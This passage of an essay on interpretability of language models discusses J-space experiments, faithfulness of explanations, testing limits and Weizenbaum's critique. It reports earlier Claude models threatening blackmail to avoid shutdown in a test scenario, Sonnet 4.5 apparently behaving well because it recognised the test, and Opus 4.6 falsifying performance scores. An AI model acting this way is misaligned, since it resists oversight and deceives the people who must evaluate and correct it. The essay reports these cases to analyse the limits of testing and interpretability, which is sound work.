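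Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several of the experiments. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. If the model had kept a separate record of the country for each question, a single replacement would have changed at most one answer.

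The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its contents, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Reading the J-space may therefore reveal much of what matters in a difficult decision but leave most of the model's processing unexplained.

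The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of how the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop a version of the theory, were among the contributors to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The experiments on spiders and countries provide evidence about the model even if the comparison with the brain turns out to be wrong.

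Gurnee and colleagues call their tool imperfect. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and in roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly unreadable. The words it finds also do little to explain why a model acts as it does. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, "manipulation" appeared in the model's J-space while it falsified a file of performance scores. An auditor could use that word as a warning, but it would not explain why the model falsified the file instead of improving the system.

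### When an explanation deserves belief

An explanation of a model can be easy to believe and still be wrong. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers came to distinguish plausible explanations, which match people's intuitions, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone interferes with the model. If a faithful explanation names certain parts as important, removing them should change the model's behavior a lot, and removing the others should change it little.

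This test assumes that removing one part has the same effect whatever the other parts are doing, which, according to the paper, is often false in neural networks. If either of two parts is enough to produce an answer, a researcher who removes only one will see no change and may wrongly conclude that it does nothing. Programmers have the same trouble with patches that interact, but they can at least read the patches. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated, so such mistakes are a serious possibility.

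*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds the stricter condition that an intervention counts as evidence only if it puts the model into a kind of state the model was trained for. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which a model may never encounter in ordinary use. By this standard, part of what they observed could be an effect of disturbing the model. The paper proposes that engineers design the training so that explanations can meet the condition, instead of looking for explanations afterwards.

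*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, proposes that researchers also measure how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, whether the explanation still holds when the wording of the prompt or the random starting values change, and whether people can use it. The attribution graph for Dallas does well on the last of these, but its makers say its coverage is incomplete.

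The work is slow, too, because people have to label the features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way for language models to do this. The method saves labour but uses one system that people do not fully understand to describe another. Researchers can limit the risk by testing the labels on the original model, as they did with Texas and California.

Outsiders can now check some of this work. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), anyone can produce attribution graphs for popular models whose weights are public. Outsiders would still need Anthropic's cooperation to examine Claude, so secrecy limits what they can learn even where the method works.

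Some researchers use the graphs to identify answers that may be unreliable. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studied models that answer from documents supplied with the question. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better-connected graphs than answers unfaithful to the documents. The researchers trained another network to predict from a graph's shape whether the answer was faithful. If this works reliably, people could learn which answers to distrust, though they still would not know what had gone wrong.

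Interest in explainability is growing. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a history of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, counts 11 papers on the subject in 2026, up from 2 in 2025.

### Capability without a theory

Trained models are evidence against Kuipers's expectation that building intelligent programs would take a deep theory. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard set-up, on interactive tasks that people can solve completely. OpenAI had no theory of intelligence from which to derive the model's weights.

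Even if such models contain a deep theory that training has discovered, as a defender of Kuipers might suppose, people have not learned that theory, which was the worry he was trying to answer. Interpretability research may eventually recover some of that knowledge, but so far it has recovered small pieces, such as the steps a model takes to get from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lederberg came closer to current practice when he proposed letting programs evolve and judging them by experience. Engineers do much the same when they train a model, test it and watch how it performs in use. Testing has given people good reason to trust many programs, but it can miss problems.

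Testing can miss rare faults. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. If people then hold ten million conversations a day with the model, it will give dangerous advice in about 1,000 of them.

A model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. In an artificial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and found that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Some earlier Claude models had threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Before it wrote anything, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space. When the researchers switched off such patterns and reran the scenario, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concluded that the model may originally have behaved well partly because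 it recognised the test. Switching off the patterns may also have disturbed the model in other ways. Even so, an ordinary test would have shown only that the model never threatened anyone.

Good test results also don't guarantee how a model will behave after its next update. *From Interpretability to Control* cites a proof that no fixed set of tests can guarantee this by looking only at a model's outputs. Two models may answer every question in a test identically but have different weights, so the same further training changes them differently. The owners of a patchwork program face a milder version of this problem, because they can read the next patch before they add it.

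Weizenbaum had a more basic objection. In his 1976 book, quoted in David Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), he conceded that computers might reach correct decisions in court cases or psychiatry, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". High test scores don't answer this objection, because a defendant may be entitled to a reason even if the machine is right more often than the judge. The objection is much weaker for a weather forecast, where people mainly want to know whether it will rain.

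### Replaced within months

Weizenbaum's claim that large programs become immune to change is the part of his warning that fits trained models least. Engineers change a model by training it further, which can alter many weights at once, even though they don't know what most of them do. They can measure the results and go back to the old weights if the new ones are worse.

Companies also replace whole models quickly. Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, about two months after the ARC Prize Foundation published results for Claude Opus 5. Weizenbaum feared that people would go on inheriting systems in which "what counts for a fact" was fixed forever, but companies have not treated their models that way so far.

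Replacing a model may still be difficult for an organisation that uses it. Suppose an insurer has built its claims procedure around one model, and the supplier withdraws it. The insurer has to test the replacement on its own cases, and employees who knew when to distrust the old model have to learn this again for the new one. The insurer may also have no practical way to go back to working without a model. It would then depend on a series of models, each kept only briefly, whereas Weizenbaum pictured people depending on a single program that they could not replace.

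Wiener's problem also gets worse when companies replace models quickly. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it about five months later. If a company replaces a model after two months, an explanation that takes five comes too late to affect how people use it. Researchers can apply the same methods to the next model, but they have to find out again which features it has and how those features interact.

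### Recent readings of Weizenbaum

Berry connects Weizenbaum directly with ChatGPT and similar systems. He credits Weizenbaum with foreseeing, in the 1972 article, how hard it would be to contest a computer's decision. He also discusses the worry that people will hesitate to modify systems whose workings nobody explicitly knows, for fear of the consequences. But much of his comparison is between ChatGPT and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's conversation program. Both appear to users as a partner in conversation, and Berry thinks this hides the machinery and human work behind them.

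Weizenbaum fully understood ELIZA, so the comparison with it does not support the argument about incomprehensible programs, but it helps explain why people trust systems that nobody understands. Berry quotes a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum cited Minsky's remark that a process seems intelligent to observers who cannot see how it produces its results. If so, people may trust a system more because it is incomprehensible, when they should be more cautious.

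Berry also quotes Weizenbaum's claim that "incomprehensibility is not a necessary property of even huge computer systems", provided that they are models of very robust theories. This condition is the best reason to apply the warning to trained models, which have no such theory behind them. Berry does not separate the lack of a theory from the other causes of incomprehensibility, and treats networks of ordinary software and generative AI as if they were obscure in the same way.

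Others give reasons to think the connection is weak. Sarasin objects that people use many tools they do not understand. This is even less convincing for trained models than for old programs, because no specialist has ever fully understood a trained model. Welsh's contrast between source code and a mass of numbers is a better reason for doubt, though he did not mention Weizenbaum. Good records and long-serving programmers might have kept a patchwork program comprehensible, but would not make a model's weights easier to read.
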